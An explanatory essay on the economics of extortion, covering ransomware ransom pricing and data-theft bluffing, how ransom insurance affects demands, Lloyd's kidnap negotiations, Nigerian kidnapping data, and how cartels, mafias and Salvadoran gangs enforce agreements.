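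A criminal whose demand for £950 is refused will be tempted to try £150. If he could do this in secret, he would collect £150 from another 30% of victims, or about £45 more per attack. If victims find out, those who would have paid £950 will wait for the lower price, and his average takings per attack will fall from £99 to about £60.

According to the Coase conjecture, a seller loses the power to charge a high price now if buyers expect him to cut it later. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues conclude that criminals should set one price and never negotiate. They expected groups that did this to earn more and others to copy them, but groups that attack large organisations often negotiate.

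Ryan and colleagues suggest that haggling was not worth the effort when ransoms were small and victims numerous, but that a single large ransom is worth haggling over, especially when the group has misjudged what the victim will pay. A private discount may also do the group little damage if future victims don't hear of it, but professional negotiators know about discounts from their earlier cases.

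### Bluffing about stolen data

A threat to publish data works only if the victim believes the criminal has the data. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*, using Dutch police records and the files of an incident response firm. In about half of the cases, it was unknown even in hindsight whether the attackers had taken any data.

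The model is a signalling game, in which one side knows something that the other can only infer from its actions. The attacker knows whether the theft succeeded. He can send the victim a signal, such as a list of file names, which is easier to produce if he has the files. She sees the signal and the ransom demand, then pays or refuses.

Meurs and colleagues calibrate their model with a 60% chance that the attacker has stolen data and a harm of 10 if it is published. Recovering the locked files is worth 20 to the victim, and paying brings legal and other costs of 10 on top of the ransom. The victim will therefore pay up to 10 if she is sure the attacker has no data, up to 20 if she is sure he has it, and up to 16 if she knows only the 60% estimate.

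If every attacker sends a list, the list tells her nothing and she pays up to 16. An attacker who sent none would look like one with no data and could get only 10. Bluffing is therefore worth 6, so honest and bluffing attackers send the same signal whenever a fake list costs less than 6. The general condition is that the chance of theft times the harm from publication must exceed the cost of faking the signal. (This assumes, as in the calibration, that getting the files back is worth more than the legal and other costs of paying.)

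Only honest attackers send a list if a fake one costs more than 10 and a real one costs less than 10. If a fake list costs between 6 and 10 and a real one is cheap, it is not stable for only honest attackers to send lists, because victims would believe them and bluffing would become profitable. It is not stable for every attacker to send one either, because lists would then no longer be worth faking. If a real list costs more than 4, it can also be stable for nobody to send one, because proof would add only 4 to the ransom.

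Meurs and colleagues judge that lists are cheap in practice, so attackers will most likely claim to have stolen data whether or not they have. They also found that making false claims more expensive can help criminals. If a real list costs 1 and a fake one costs 2.5, raising the cost of a fake above 10 stops the bluffing, and attackers who really have data can charge 20 instead of 16. The average ransom is 16 either way, but criminals' average profit rises by 1 because they no longer spend money on fake lists.

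A group's reputation for stealing data also helps it to bluff. The incident response firm sometimes found no trace of theft but took a group's claim to have stolen data seriously because the group was known for doing so. A group that steals data more often can therefore charge more when it has failed to steal any.

Proof of what was stolen can also backfire on the attackers. One victim with good backups decided from the attackers' list that the files didn't matter and refused to pay, and the group published them. Another victim with backups saw that the list included customers' data and paid solely to prevent publication. Attackers often can't tell how sensitive the files are. In a related model from *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware* (Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright, 2023), attackers earn substantially less when only the victim knows what the data are worth.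 The practical advice for victims is to avoid revealing that value during negotiations.

### Why a vow never to pay is hard to keep

If every victim could commit to refusing to pay, extortion for money would stop. In 1988 the economists Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler modelled such commitments by governments facing terrorist hostage-takers, and Cartwright and colleagues adapted their model to a single ransomware attack.

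If a victim has vowed not to pay, and would lose 100 by refusing but only 40 by paying, keeping the vow costs her 60. The attack has already happened, so if she will never face another, she gains nothing by refusing. The criminal can work this out beforehand, so the vow doesn't deter him. Good security might deter him, but failed attacks cost criminals very little. If a failed attempt costs him 1 and a successful one brings in 40, she has to block about 98% of attempts before he gives up.

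A government that expects to face many hostage-takers has an added reason to refuse one, because refusal may discourage the next. Suppose that one refusal ends all further attacks, while one payment brings a new attack, with the same ransom, in every later period. Refusing is then worthwhile if the victim's discount factor, the weight it gives the next period relative to the current one, is at least 1 − ransom/harm. For a harm of 100, that threshold is 0.6 if the ransom is 40 and 0.9 if the ransom is 10, so the victim must care more about the future to refuse a smaller demand.

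Most ransomware victims can't expect such a return. A firm that refuses bears the whole loss, while the benefit of discouraging criminals goes mainly to other firms. Lapan and Sandler allowed for the possibility that even a government's refusal may not deter attackers who also want publicity. Governments can also become less patient, and Cartwright and colleagues cite evidence that democracies are more likely to pay terrorists' ransom demands shortly before elections.

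When the same two sides meet repeatedly, both may have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson modelled this case with each side unsure whether the other would ever give in. The result is a game of chicken in which both sides usually hold out each round, though this harms both, and there is a small chance that one gives in. The first to give in reveals that it was never committed to holding out, and usually does badly from then on. Two sides that would both rather settle can therefore fight for a long time.

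### Insurance that helps a victim refuse

Insurance can reduce a victim's losses from refusing to pay. But many policies also reimburse ransoms, which reduces the cost of paying. *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand* (Perdikakis, 2026) separates these two effects.

In his model, a firm accepts a demand if the ransom minus its ransom cover is no more than the harm from refusing minus its cover for that harm. The highest ransom it will accept is therefore

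harm + ransom cover − refusal cover.

Suppose a firm would lose 100 by refusing to pay a ransom, and the criminal could sell its stolen data elsewhere for 20. Without insurance, the firm will pay up to 100. If its policy covers only 20 of ransom, it will pay up to 120. If the policy also covers the full loss from refusing, it will pay at most 20. The criminal will still accept 20, because he can't get more by selling the data.

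Perdikakis shows that insurance reliably lowers the ransom only if criminals can see the policy. When they can, the ransom falls to what the data would fetch elsewhere. When they can't, they have to guess, and their guesses can be self-fulfilling. If they expect firms to have ransom cover of 70, they demand 70, and insurers who expect that demand provide that much cover. Any ransom between 20 and 100 can persist this way. Security specialists advise firms to keep their policies where hackers can't find them, but in this model a firm with full cover for refusal would gain from letting attackers see its policy.

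Even when insurance is hidden, it can make criminals better off in the model only if firms are short of cash. Suppose a firm stands to lose 100 and can raise only 40 on its own. Without an insurance market, the criminal would demand 40. With hidden policies, the ransom might settle at 70, because insurers supply the missing money. Firms would also be worse off, because a monopoly insurer can charge a high premium when a firm that declined insurance would face the same demand for 70, be unable to pay and lose 100. If the ransom settled below 40, firms would gain and criminals would lose.

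Perdikakis therefore recommends capping ransom cover at what the firm could have paid without insurance, and ideally close to what the criminal could get for the data elsewhere. He would not cap cover for the costs of refusing to pay, and he doesn't think his results justify banning ransom insurance altogether.

In the model, the insured firm decides whether to pay the ransom, and it loses nothing by refusing. But an insurer that had to pay out 100 after a refusal would rather contribute to a ransom of 90. If criminals expect the insurer to contribute, the policy no longer commits anyone to refusing.

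## Interviews and case records: kidnapping for ransom

Kidnap insurers routinely contribute to ransoms. Shortland's research suggests that they have kept ransoms low by taking charge of how their customers negotiate, even though the reasoning above implies that their money should encourage kidnappers to ask for more.

Kidnap insurance dates from 1932, but for about four decades insurers merely refunded the ransom after families and employers had haggled with the kidnappers alone. An uninsured case from the early 1970s shows how badly such negotiations could go. Guerrillas in Argentina seized Jorge and Juan Born, executives of a grain company, and demanded $100 million. Jorge Born, who knew how much the company could raise, negotiated the price himself while in captivity and settled for $60 million. The New York Review of Books retells the story in a review of Shortland's *Kidnap* and of a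 book by Joel Simon, then head of the Committee to Protect Journalists. Simon estimates that most kidnappers now settle for 5 to 10% of their opening demand. The insurers' role began to change in the mid-1970s, when a London insurance broker, Julian Radcliffe, came up with the idea for Control Risks, a consultancy that would advise insured families and firms during the negotiation.

### The insurers at Lloyd's

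Shortland interviewed insurers, security consultants, employers, hostages' families and negotiators on both sides, and she obtained the full transcript of one negotiation with pirates. Many of her interviewees earn their living from the system they described. Their case files are confidential, so outsiders can check little of what they said.

About 20 firms, known as syndicates, compete to sell kidnap insurance at Lloyd's, where their underwriters sit a few feet apart in the same office. In Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016), Shortland explains that these competitors tell each other, in confidence, how their cases ended. A negotiator can therefore find out what kidnappers in a given area usually accept and whether a particular gang has killed hostages before.

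The insurers worry most about ransoms that are too large or paid too quickly. Whoever pays such a ransom gets the hostage back sooner, but most of the cost falls on later victims and their insurers. Shortland's main example, in The Conversation's *Inside the ransom business*, is Somalia. For decades, Somalis hijacked a few ships a year and released the crews after some months for low six-figure sums. Then nervous negotiators offered millions to speed up the releases, news of the profits spread, and piracy grew into a threat to world trade.

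Each insurer wants the others to hold out for low ransoms but is tempted to close its own cases early. A contract between them wouldn't help, because ransoms vary so much that nobody could prove a negotiator had overpaid. Shortland's *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2016) notes that economic theory predicts either a single insurer, which would bear all the costs of its mistakes, or a government regulator. Lloyd's is something in between. It can expel a syndicate that breaks the common rules, and underwriters shun colleagues who hide or leak information about cases. An expelled insurer would lose access to the records it needs to price its policies. In effect, the syndicates are a cartel of buyers who agree to keep ransoms low.

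The policies also have limits similar to the cap on ransom cover that Perdikakis recommends. After a 1986 kidnapping in Ireland caused a public row, the industry argued that insurance didn't inflate ransoms, because policies only reimbursed the payer and covered less than the policyholder was worth. Employers who bought cover had to keep it secret, even from the employees it protected.

### How a managed negotiation works

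Conversable Economist, an economics blog, quotes one of Shortland's cases, in which kidnappers demanded $1 million for the owner of a Mexican company and threatened to mutilate him. An adviser sent by the insurer told the family that earlier cases in the area had settled at around $100,000. The hostage's brother, the only person who spoke to the kidnappers, offered $40,000 and then raised the offer by smaller and smaller amounts. After 16 days, the hostage's wife pawned her rings to bring the total to $99,814. The kidnappers accepted this and released the hostage.

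In a managed case, the adviser first finds out whether the caller holds a living hostage. In a "virtual" kidnapping, criminals demand a ransom for someone they don't hold, such as a person who is at the cinema and can't answer the phone. Proof of life makes the threat believable. Like a ransomware group's offer to unlock two or three files, it also shows that the kidnappers are able to keep their promise, but it is no evidence that they will.

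Raising the offer by less each time makes the family's claim that it has no more money believable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a family opens at $40,000, first adds $30,000 and then halves each increase. The kidnappers can never get more than $100,000, however long they wait. If each further round costs them $4,000 in food, guards and risk, they should stop at $92,500, because the next increase would bring in only $3,750.

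Kidnappers test the family's claim with silence and threats, a stage that negotiators call "wringing the towel dry". In *Held to ransom*, Shortland (2019) stresses that the family must never respond to a threat by offering more money. If it does, the kidnappers will repeat the threat and escalate the violence until doing so no longer raises the offer.

Kidnappers can also discover that a claim of poverty is false. Somali pirates who seized the crew of the Danish-owned ship Leopard in 2011 first demanded $10 million and came down to $6 million when the shipowner said he was nearly bankrupt. Danish media then revealed that he was a multimillionaire. The pirates raised their demand to $15 million and later to $35 million, and held the crew for 839 days before settling for $6.9 million.

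Specialists deliver the money and collect the hostage, because police, thieves or a rival gang may otherwise intercept the ransom. Using specialists also makes the family's promise to pay more believable, and should prevent accidents that either side could mistake for cheating.

The release comes last, when the kidnappers already have the money and the hostage may be able to identify them. Long haggling also helps at this stage, because kidnappers who are convinced that the family has nothing left gain little by keeping a hostage they must feed and guard. A quick, generous payment suggests that a second demand would succeed. The Hong Kong property tycoon Teddy Wang came home in 1983 after his wife paid $11 million. Kidnappers took him again in 1990 and never returned him, although she paid $60 million.

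Kidnappers' other reason to release a hostage is that it helps them in later ransom deals. According to Shortland, insurers use what they know to ensure that honest kidnappers get a minimal reward in those deals, while murderous kidnappers and thieving go-betweens are penalised for their record. One kidnapper, quoted by Good Authority, said that nobody will deal with a man known for "blowing his victims' brains out".

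### What the return rate can tell us

In an interview with King's College London, Shortland said that more than 97% of insured hostages return home safely. For the rest, the main causes are existing illnesses and escape attempts, so outright broken promises by kidnappers must be even rarer.

But around 90% of all kidnappings also end with the hostage alive, according to figures in The New York Review of Books, and hardly any of those hostages have insurance. Foreigners, who are the most likely to be insured, make up 2–6% of victims, depending on the region. Control Risks' *The Global Advisor Kidnap & extortive crime* (2026), which draws on publicly reported cases, likewise found that 97% of victims in the last quarter of 2025 were kidnapped in their own country. If nine in ten hostages come home without an insurer's help, insurers can't be the main reason kidnappers release people.

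They may still explain part of the gap between 90% and 97%, though some of it comes from selection. Insurers vet their customers and reward precautions. Their customers tend to be companies and rich families, whose members kidnappers have good reason to keep alive. The law also bars insurers from paying designated terrorist groups, which removes many of the most dangerous cases from their record. But Shortland argues that the insurers' restraint makes kidnapping safer for everyone. If so, the gap understates the insurers' effect, and we can't work out the size of that effect from the two rates alone.

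Nigeria has rare data on kidnap victims who mostly have no insurance. Its statistics bureau surveyed households about the year to April 2024 and found that kidnappers had released 82.1% of victims, killed 12.8% and still held 3.3%, according to a Voice of America report carried by allAfrica. News Agency of Nigeria's *Kidnapping incidence estimated at 2.2m cases* reports that only 65% of affected households paid a ransom, so kidnappers could have broken their promise to fewer than 12.8% of the families who paid.

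### Gossip, insurers and governments

If kidnappers are restrained by concern for their own reputations, the effect should be strongest where they live in the same communities as their victims. Shortland reports that gossip and social sanctions often restrain kidnappers there, and that some countries have elaborate customs for treating hostages. A gang that cheats one family will have trouble with the next, because the families know each other. But a local strongman or mafia often also punishes kidnappers who operate on its territory without permission, so it is hard to say how much of the restraint comes from reputation.

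Some local kidnappers need hardly any trust. In an "express" kidnapping, they drive the victim to a cash machine, take the daily limit and let him go, sometimes after waiting until midnight to withdraw it again. This takes hours, so nobody has to rely on a promise for long.

A foreigner's family has no such gossip and will probably never deal with kidnappers again. Insurers' shared records replace the gossip. In the earlier model, these records raise the detection probability. They work only if kidnappers care about their reputation, and some clearly do. Somali pirates had a written code of conduct that fined guards for hurting hostages, and they sent receipts for bottled water. For many years, pirates in the Niger Delta returned hostages within a week for around $10,000.

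Neither gossip nor insurers govern terrorist kidnappings. Governments negotiate instead, and a government can't plausibly claim to have run out of money. In October 2020, according to Davids, Mali's new government freed 204 alleged and convicted militants and paid about €10 million in exchange for four hostages. The hostages came home, so the militants kept their promise without an insurer overseeing the deal, but nothing restrained the price.

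Terrorists are also less restrained in their violence. They often torture or kill citizens of countries that refuse to negotiate, to put pressure on governments that will. Shortland points out that some governments respond to a murder by raising their offers. A group holding several hostages can then earn more by killing one, and a reputation for carrying out threats becomes more valuable to it than one for treating captives well. She attributes the high ransoms and murders to the insurers' absence. That may be partly right, but terrorists also want publicity and political concessions, and they might kill hostages even if Lloyd's handled every case.

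### Nigeria

Most Nigerian hostages have neither an insurer nor an effective police force to help them. SBM Intelligence, a research firm in Lagos, publishes yearly figures on kidnapping for ransom. This section takes the figures for the year to June 2026, and most of those for the previous year, from Nairametrics' *Nigerians pay N7.78 billion ransom as kidnappings surge 66%* (2026). The previous year's count of civilian deaths is from BusinessDay.

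| | July 2024 to June 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People abducted | 4,722 | 7,825 |
| People killed (at least) | 762 | 1,142 |
| Civilians among the dead | 563 | 895 |
| Ransom demanded | 48 billion naira | 22.86 billion naira |
| Ransom paid (at least) | 2.56 billion naira | 7.78 billion naira |
| Share of demands paid | 5.35% | 34% |

Ransoms in the second year totalled about $5.8 million. Civilian deaths rose more slowly than abductions, with about 12 deaths for every 100 people abducted in the first year and 11 in the second. Some of the dead may not have been hostages.

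One faction of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement, accounts for nearly all of the jump in the share of demands paid, so the jump does not show that kidnappers in general gained bargaining power. That faction and its allies collected 7 billion naira from eight cases, or 76% of what they asked. Other gangs collected 5.3% of their demands, at the low end of the range Simon considers normal. The previous year's 5.35% is also misleading, because a single incident in Delta State made up over 62% of all demands, according to Nigerian Bulletin. Without that demand, and assuming little was paid on it, the share would have been about 14%.

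Two mass kidnappings accounted for almost all of the 7 billion naira. The faction reportedly received 5 billion naira for 416 people from Ngoshe in Borno State, exactly what it had demanded, and 2 billion for 315 children and staff from a school in Papiri. Nwanze, who leads SBM, cites an AFP investigation in which intelligence sources alleged that the government paid for the schoolchildren. The information minister has called an earlier report of such a payment baseless, according to Peoples Gazette's *Terrorists, bandits abducted 7,800 Nigerians in one year, collected N7 billion ransom* (2026). If the government paid, this would fit Shortland's view that states overpay.

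All of these totals are uncertain. SBM relies on public reports, so it must miss many cases that never reach the news, and it could establish the exact ransom in only 70 incidents. The official household survey estimated 2.2 million kidnapping incidents in a single year and ransoms of 2.2 trillion naira, nearly 300 times SBM's latest figure. The survey may count some kidnappings more than once if several households report the same victim.

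### The killings at Banga

In early 2025, gunmen abducted more than 50 people from Banga, a village in Zamfara, the Nigerian state with the most kidnappings. They reportedly demanded a million naira, then about $655, for each captive. In late July they released 18 people. A local official said they had killed at least 35 others despite receiving the ransom (BBC News, *Nigeria kidnappers kill 35 hostages even after ransom paid*, 2025).

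Relatives told Ibrahim and Auwal (2025) that they had bargained the gang down from 150 million naira to 50 million and sold livestock and crops to raise the money. The resulting article, *How Bandits Killed 38 Villagers In Zamfara After Collecting N50m Ransom*, reports 38 deaths. Some of the dead were children who had starved, others had died under torture, and the gang had shot about ten because it had not received a further ransom.

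A villager quoted in *Zamfara* (2025) said instead that only the 18 survivors had paid and that the gang killed the rest because they hadn't. If so, the gang kept its promise and carried out its threat. The official, the relatives and other residents interviewed by AFP all said that the village had paid, so the gang more likely broke its promise. But a family in another village who heard only that 35 hostages had died couldn't tell whether the gang had broken a promise or carried out a threat. Cartwright and colleagues identified the same problem with reports of destroyed files.

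The case fits poorly with the idea that reputation keeps kidnappers honest. Residents blamed a gang leader known as Dan Sadiya, who is said to control the area. People knew his name, and he could expect to extort money from the same villages again, so according to the theory so far, he should have been among the most reliable kidnappers.

One possible explanation is that each captive was worth little. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Nigerian kidnappers used to target the wealthy and prominent, and so had a strong reason to keep them alive. Nearly 80% of the victims SBM counted in the latest year were taken in groups of five or more, which averaged about 16 people. A gang that holds 50 poor villagers loses little by killing one, and may frighten the other families into paying more. The state government offered another explanation, that military pressure had made the gangs desperate.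 A leader who expects to die soon has little reason to protect his reputation. However, residents said that the gangs moved about freely in daylight.

Other kidnappers have broken their promises. In the latest year, SBM recorded at least six incidents in which kidnappers killed victims after receiving a ransom, compared with 86 in which it could confirm a payment. That would be about 7%, though such killings are probably more likely to make the news than an ordinary release. According to Arise News, SBM warned in 2024 that kidnappers were "increasingly breaking trust" and had killed more than four people who were delivering ransoms and abducted three others. Control Risks' *Kidnap and extortion in 2026* describes capable groups in Nigeria, Haiti and Mexico that take the agreed ransom and then demand another while still holding the victim. A further demand on someone who has already paid is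 called re-extortion.

### Why families kept paying

Families can rationally pay kidnappers they don't trust. Suppose a family believes that paying would raise a hostage's chance of coming home from 30% to 80%. It should pay if it values the hostage's life at more than twice the ransom. If news of a massacre lowers the 80% to 50%, it should still pay if it values that life at more than five times the ransom. At $655 per hostage, almost any family that could raise the money would pay.

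To refuse to pay a ransom, families also need some hope that refusing will work, and in much of northern Nigeria they have very little. Families told the BBC that they pay because the government can't keep them safe, and nobody has gone to prison under a 2022 law against paying. Tuki (2026), in *A nation on the edge*, analysed a national survey and found limited trust in the police.

Tuki also found that nearly one in three Nigerians personally knew someone who had been kidnapped in the previous five years. Those people can judge the chances of a hostage's return without relying on the news. If the official survey is roughly right, more than four in five of the victims they know of came back. A few notorious breaches do little to change that impression, much as one bad case hardly matters to victims in Cartwright and Cartwright's model who look at many earlier ones. Each gang can then break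 some promises with little harm to itself, so long as most hostages in the country still come home.

### What cyber insurance lacks

Ransomware victims often have insurance, so their insurers could have imposed the same order as Lloyd's. At a workshop with King's College London, Shortland and two colleagues at RUSI, a London defence think tank, asked 25 underwriters, brokers, advisers and negotiators to compare the kidnap and cyber insurance industries, in which they worked. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* reports that kidnap insurers have made their customers harder targets, taken control of negotiations and stopped each other from competing in ways that would endanger the whole market.

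Cyber insurers had done much less. They had struggled to agree on minimum security standards, so customers made their own security decisions. They had no shared view of how best to negotiate and hadn't found ways to drive ransoms down, especially when criminals had stolen data. Their market was competitive and growing fast, and they had built no institution that could make each insurer put the common interest ahead of its own.

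*How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response* found that cyber insurers control which firms get work responding to attacks, and that they favour firms with low hourly rates, good relations with other firms and service good enough to avoid disputes. This is private governance much like that at Lloyd's, but these criteria govern the cost of the response and do nothing to limit what criminals earn.

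In King's College London's *From Somali Pirates to Ransomware* (2026), Shortland recalls that insurers paid the first, small ransoms without question because they wanted their customers back in business. Ransoms then kept growing, as they had in Somalia. Once inside a victim's network, ransomware groups can also read its accounts. This makes it hard for the victim to plead poverty because, like Jorge Born, it is negotiating with people who are well informed about what it can afford.

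The workshop's participants agreed that cyber insurers couldn't simply copy the kidnap negotiators' methods. One difference is whether the victim can tell that the promise was kept. A family knows whether the hostage has come home and can tell its insurer the same day, and the other syndicates can use that information in the next case. A company that has paid a group to delete stolen data has no comparable way to know whether the group did so.

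## Court and archive records: how cartels and mafias enforce agreements

Firms that secretly fix prices can't easily check on one another, and no court will enforce their agreement. Economists can study how cartels dealt with members who cheated because prosecutors have seized the papers of many cartels, and others operated openly where price-fixing was legal.

### The temptation to undercut

Suppose four firms share a monthly profit of 100 equally. A firm that cuts its price slightly can take almost every customer, and so almost the whole 100, until the others respond. If the others abandon the agreement for good a month later, and competition then wipes out everyone's profit, the cheat has given up 25 a month for one month's profit of almost 100.

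Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, a survey of research on cartels, give the general condition for honesty to pay. With n equal firms, it works out as

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n,

where δ is the discount factor. The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. These thresholds are far above the 0.04 for a ransomware group that can return files cheaply, because a cartel member has much more to gain by cheating. The others therefore have to watch it more closely.

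Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that whether a cartel can stop its members from cheating depends on how soon the others find out. Cheats offer secret discounts to only a few buyers, because a firm that took all its rivals' customers would be discovered at once. If a rival has a 1% chance of learning about each discount, a firm that gives it to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being caught. With 1,000 customers, discovery is almost certain. Stigler therefore expected cartel members to keep to the agreed price for small shops even while secretly undercutting one another to win large chains. He expected cartels to work best against governments, which open sealed bids in public and so reveal who has undercut whom.

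Other buyers may invent lower offers to see whether a seller will match them. A firm that suspects cheating therefore has to look at which customers it has lost, although a few always leave for reasons of their own. Stigler calculated how much business a cheat could take before its rivals' losses looked too large to be chance. In a market with two sellers, where 95% of customers normally stay with their supplier, a cheat could add about 7% to its sales if there were 20 buyers, but only 1.5% if there were 400.

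*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky, since a fair die would produce a result at least that bad about 8% of the time. If the player loses 400 rounds out of 1,000 with the same odds, they should conclude that the die is unfair.

### Price wars that punish nobody in particular

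Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out what a cartel can do when it never gets such clear evidence. The firms in their model see the market price but not each other's output. An unexpectedly low price may mean that a firm has cheated by producing too much, or only that demand is weak. Whatever the cause, if the price falls below a set level, all the firms start a price war and return to the agreement after a fixed time.

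Suppose, with invented numbers, that each firm earns 25 in a month of cooperation and nothing during a price war. Cheating for a month would bring a firm an extra 10. The price falls low enough to start a war in 10% of months if nobody cheats and in 40% if somebody does, so cheating adds 30 percentage points to the risk. If we ignore discounting, a one-month war costs each firm about 23, which makes the expected cost of cheating about 7, and cheating pays. A two-month war costs about 42, the expected cost rises to 12.5, and cheating no longer pays. (The wars cost slightly less than one or two months' profit because another war might have interrupted those months anyway.)

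These firms spend about two months in every twelve in price wars, although none of them has cheated and all of them can infer this. If they skipped the price wars for that reason, cheating would become profitable again.

Economists have tested this idea on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. The cartel, which was legal at the time, set official rates and gave each railway a share of the traffic. In 1983 Robert Porter analysed 328 weeks of its prices and shipments, from 1880 to 1886. He rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs alone explained the price movements, and concluded that the railways had switched between cooperating and competing. He estimated that they cooperated in 246 of those weeks, while press reports from the time imply 203, according to figures in Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), *Commodity Market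 Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*.

Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, found that unexpected changes in demand seemed to start the price wars. There was little sign that the wars followed weeks in which one railway carried an unusual share of the grain, as they should have if they were a response to evidence of cheating. Mariuzzo and Walsh reached the same conclusion by comparing New York grain futures with the prices that followed.

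Green and Porter's model predicts this, but a bad season could also start a price war among firms that were quarrelling without any such plan. Paul MacAvoy, who studied the nineteenth-century railway cartels in the 1960s, thought they failed because nobody could stop members from cheating. Levenstein and Suslow complain that later researchers have forgotten this view and treat the committee as a model of success.

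### How lasting cartels kept order

Most of the cartels that lasted kept order in ways that did less damage than price wars. In the large samples that Levenstein and Suslow compare, average cartel duration ranges from 3.7 to 10 years. They also looked at detailed histories of about 50 cartels in 19 industries. Cheating ended only three of these cartels. New competitors ended just over a third, and failed bargaining, often over how to adjust the agreement when conditions changed, ended about a quarter. In the large samples, "cheating and disagreement" accounts for between 24% and 59% of breakdowns, but that category includes both secret price cuts and open quarrels over market shares.

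Successful cartels worked hard to monitor their members. Some sold everything through a joint agency, which left members little chance to offer discounts. European cardboard producers reported their orders, sales and output to a Swiss firm called Fides, which returned the combined totals. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, junior executives known as "the sherpas" exchanged sales figures every month. A company that had exceeded its quota had to buy acid the next year from one that had fallen short. American sugar refiners had an institute where a firm accused of cheating could defend itself.

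Monitoring worked because members could punish a cheat. American and German producers of bromine, a chemical used in medicines and photography, had agreed to reserve some regions for the Germans. When the First World War stopped German exports, the Dow Chemical Company realised that the Germans could no longer retaliate and began selling in their territory. Dow valued the new sales more than any reputation it had for keeping agreements.

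But cartels that carry out punishments tend not to last. Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied recent international cartels and separated those that competition authorities broke up from those that collapsed by themselves. Cartels that had agreed in advance how to compensate members when demand shifted were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Retaliation may have caused the collapse or only been a symptom of an agreement that was already failing. Cartels' survival also depended on changes in how their own members discounted the future, as the formula above predicts, but not on market interest rates.

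### The mafia as a seller of guarantees

An industry made up of hundreds of small firms will struggle to run a scheme like the citric acid one, and some industries have relied on a mafia instead. The economist Oriana Bandiera describes enforcing cartels as one of the few services that the Sicilian mafia and its American counterpart have provided throughout their history. In New York, for example, mafia members policed an agreement among rubbish collectors that assigned each customer to a single firm. Stigler had listed assigning customers as one of the most efficient ways to prevent secret discounts, because a firm that offers them can't win any customers. The mafia enforces the agreement as a third party, as at Lloyd's, but does so by threatening violence.

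In *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), the sociologist Diego Gambetta argued that the mafia's main product is protection, which includes enforcing contracts where the state can't or won't. He worked mostly from court transcripts and investigators' files, with some interviews, according to the economist Chris Blattman. A cattle breeder told Gambetta that when a butcher comes to buy an animal, each man knows the other wants to cheat him, so they bring in a third man to guarantee the deal and both pay him a percentage.

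A guarantor of this kind needs both sides to believe that he will punish a cheat and won't favour whoever offers him more. If they believe it, he rarely has to step in or use violence, so his reputation is his most valuable asset. Gambetta also pointed out that a mafioso profits from distrust, since a butcher and a breeder who trusted each other would have no use for him.

A mafia can use the same reputation to extort money. Bandiera argues that the Sicilian mafia first gained standing by enforcing agreements for the island's upper classes, then used its reputation for violence to extort money from others. A shopkeeper who pays the mafia may therefore be buying real protection from thieves and dishonest suppliers, protection only from the mafia itself, or, often, some of each.

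### Impostors

*The role of information and reputation in the Mafia* (Smith and Varese, 2001) models what happens when criminals with no connection to the mafia use its name to demand money. In the model, shopkeepers pay because they fear punishment, but their willingness to pay attracts impostors, so shopkeepers start trying to find out who is genuine.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this leads to violence. A stranger asks a shopkeeper for 30. If he is a real mafioso and she refuses, he does damage worth 100. If he is an impostor, he leaves. She should pay if she thinks the chance he is real is above 30%.

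If every shopkeeper paid, impostors would keep arriving until only 30% of callers were genuine. Shopkeepers would then lose nothing on average by refusing, and some would refuse. If posing as a mafioso carries risks worth 10 to the impostor, the share of shopkeepers who pay settles at a third, because an impostor then expects to collect exactly 10. The other two thirds refuse, and 30% of them have refused a real mafioso, who has to punish them or be taken for a fake himself. One visit in five therefore ends in violence, even though every shopkeeper believes that the mafia carries out its threats.

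The mafia can reduce this violence by making it more dangerous to pose as a mafioso. If the risk to an impostor rises from 10 to 20, two thirds of shopkeepers pay and only one visit in ten ends in violence. Above 30, there are no impostors and every shopkeeper pays. A mafia therefore has good reason to punish people who misuse its name more harshly than it punishes people who refuse to pay. Ransomware groups usually can't punish impostors because they don't know where their imitators live.

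### Fifty thousand extortion payments

Most evidence on protection money comes from trials or surveys, but Brown, Montero and colleagues (2024), in *Market Structure and Extortion*, obtained the accounts of a company that had paid it. The unnamed company distributes food, medicines and other goods to shops across El Salvador, where two gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, controlled much of the country.

Before a delivery in gang territory, the driver stopped to meet a gang member and phoned the company's security team. The team confirmed the price with the gang member directly, so that drivers couldn't pocket money by inventing demands. The team recorded 51,576 payments between March 2012 and March 2019. They averaged about $8 each, and about $16 a day for a truck that had to pay, roughly half the cost of employing its driver.

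Paying gave the company the right to deliver to shops in that gang's territory, and the two sides sometimes agreed a price for up to two months ahead. Gangs attacked drivers or seized goods when companies refused to pay, but they generally preferred a steady income to violence that would keep trucks away. The distributor told the researchers that it had mostly avoided confrontations. The gangs' restraint fits the basic model of reputation, since the same trucks came back week after week.

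In March 2016 the two gangs agreed to stop invading each other's territory. They negotiated the pact without the government and set up a committee of 12 to settle boundary disputes. "There's always someone that shoots, but that is why we are here," one representative said. The pact was in effect a collusive cartel that divided up territory instead of customers. Homicides in El Salvador fell by nearly half within three months and stayed near that level until 2019.

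Brown and colleagues measured the pact's effect on extortion by comparing municipalities where the gangs had been fighting each other with municipalities where one gang had committed nearly all the killings. That gang already had a local monopoly, so the pact should have changed little there. Payments in the contested municipalities rose by 20 to 25% relative to the others, and by 35% where the local economy was more developed. Threats against those who had to pay also became more common. The distributor passed much of the cost on to shops. Pharmacies raised drug prices by 8%, and hospital visits rose by 9% for chronic illnesses that get worse when patients miss their medicine.

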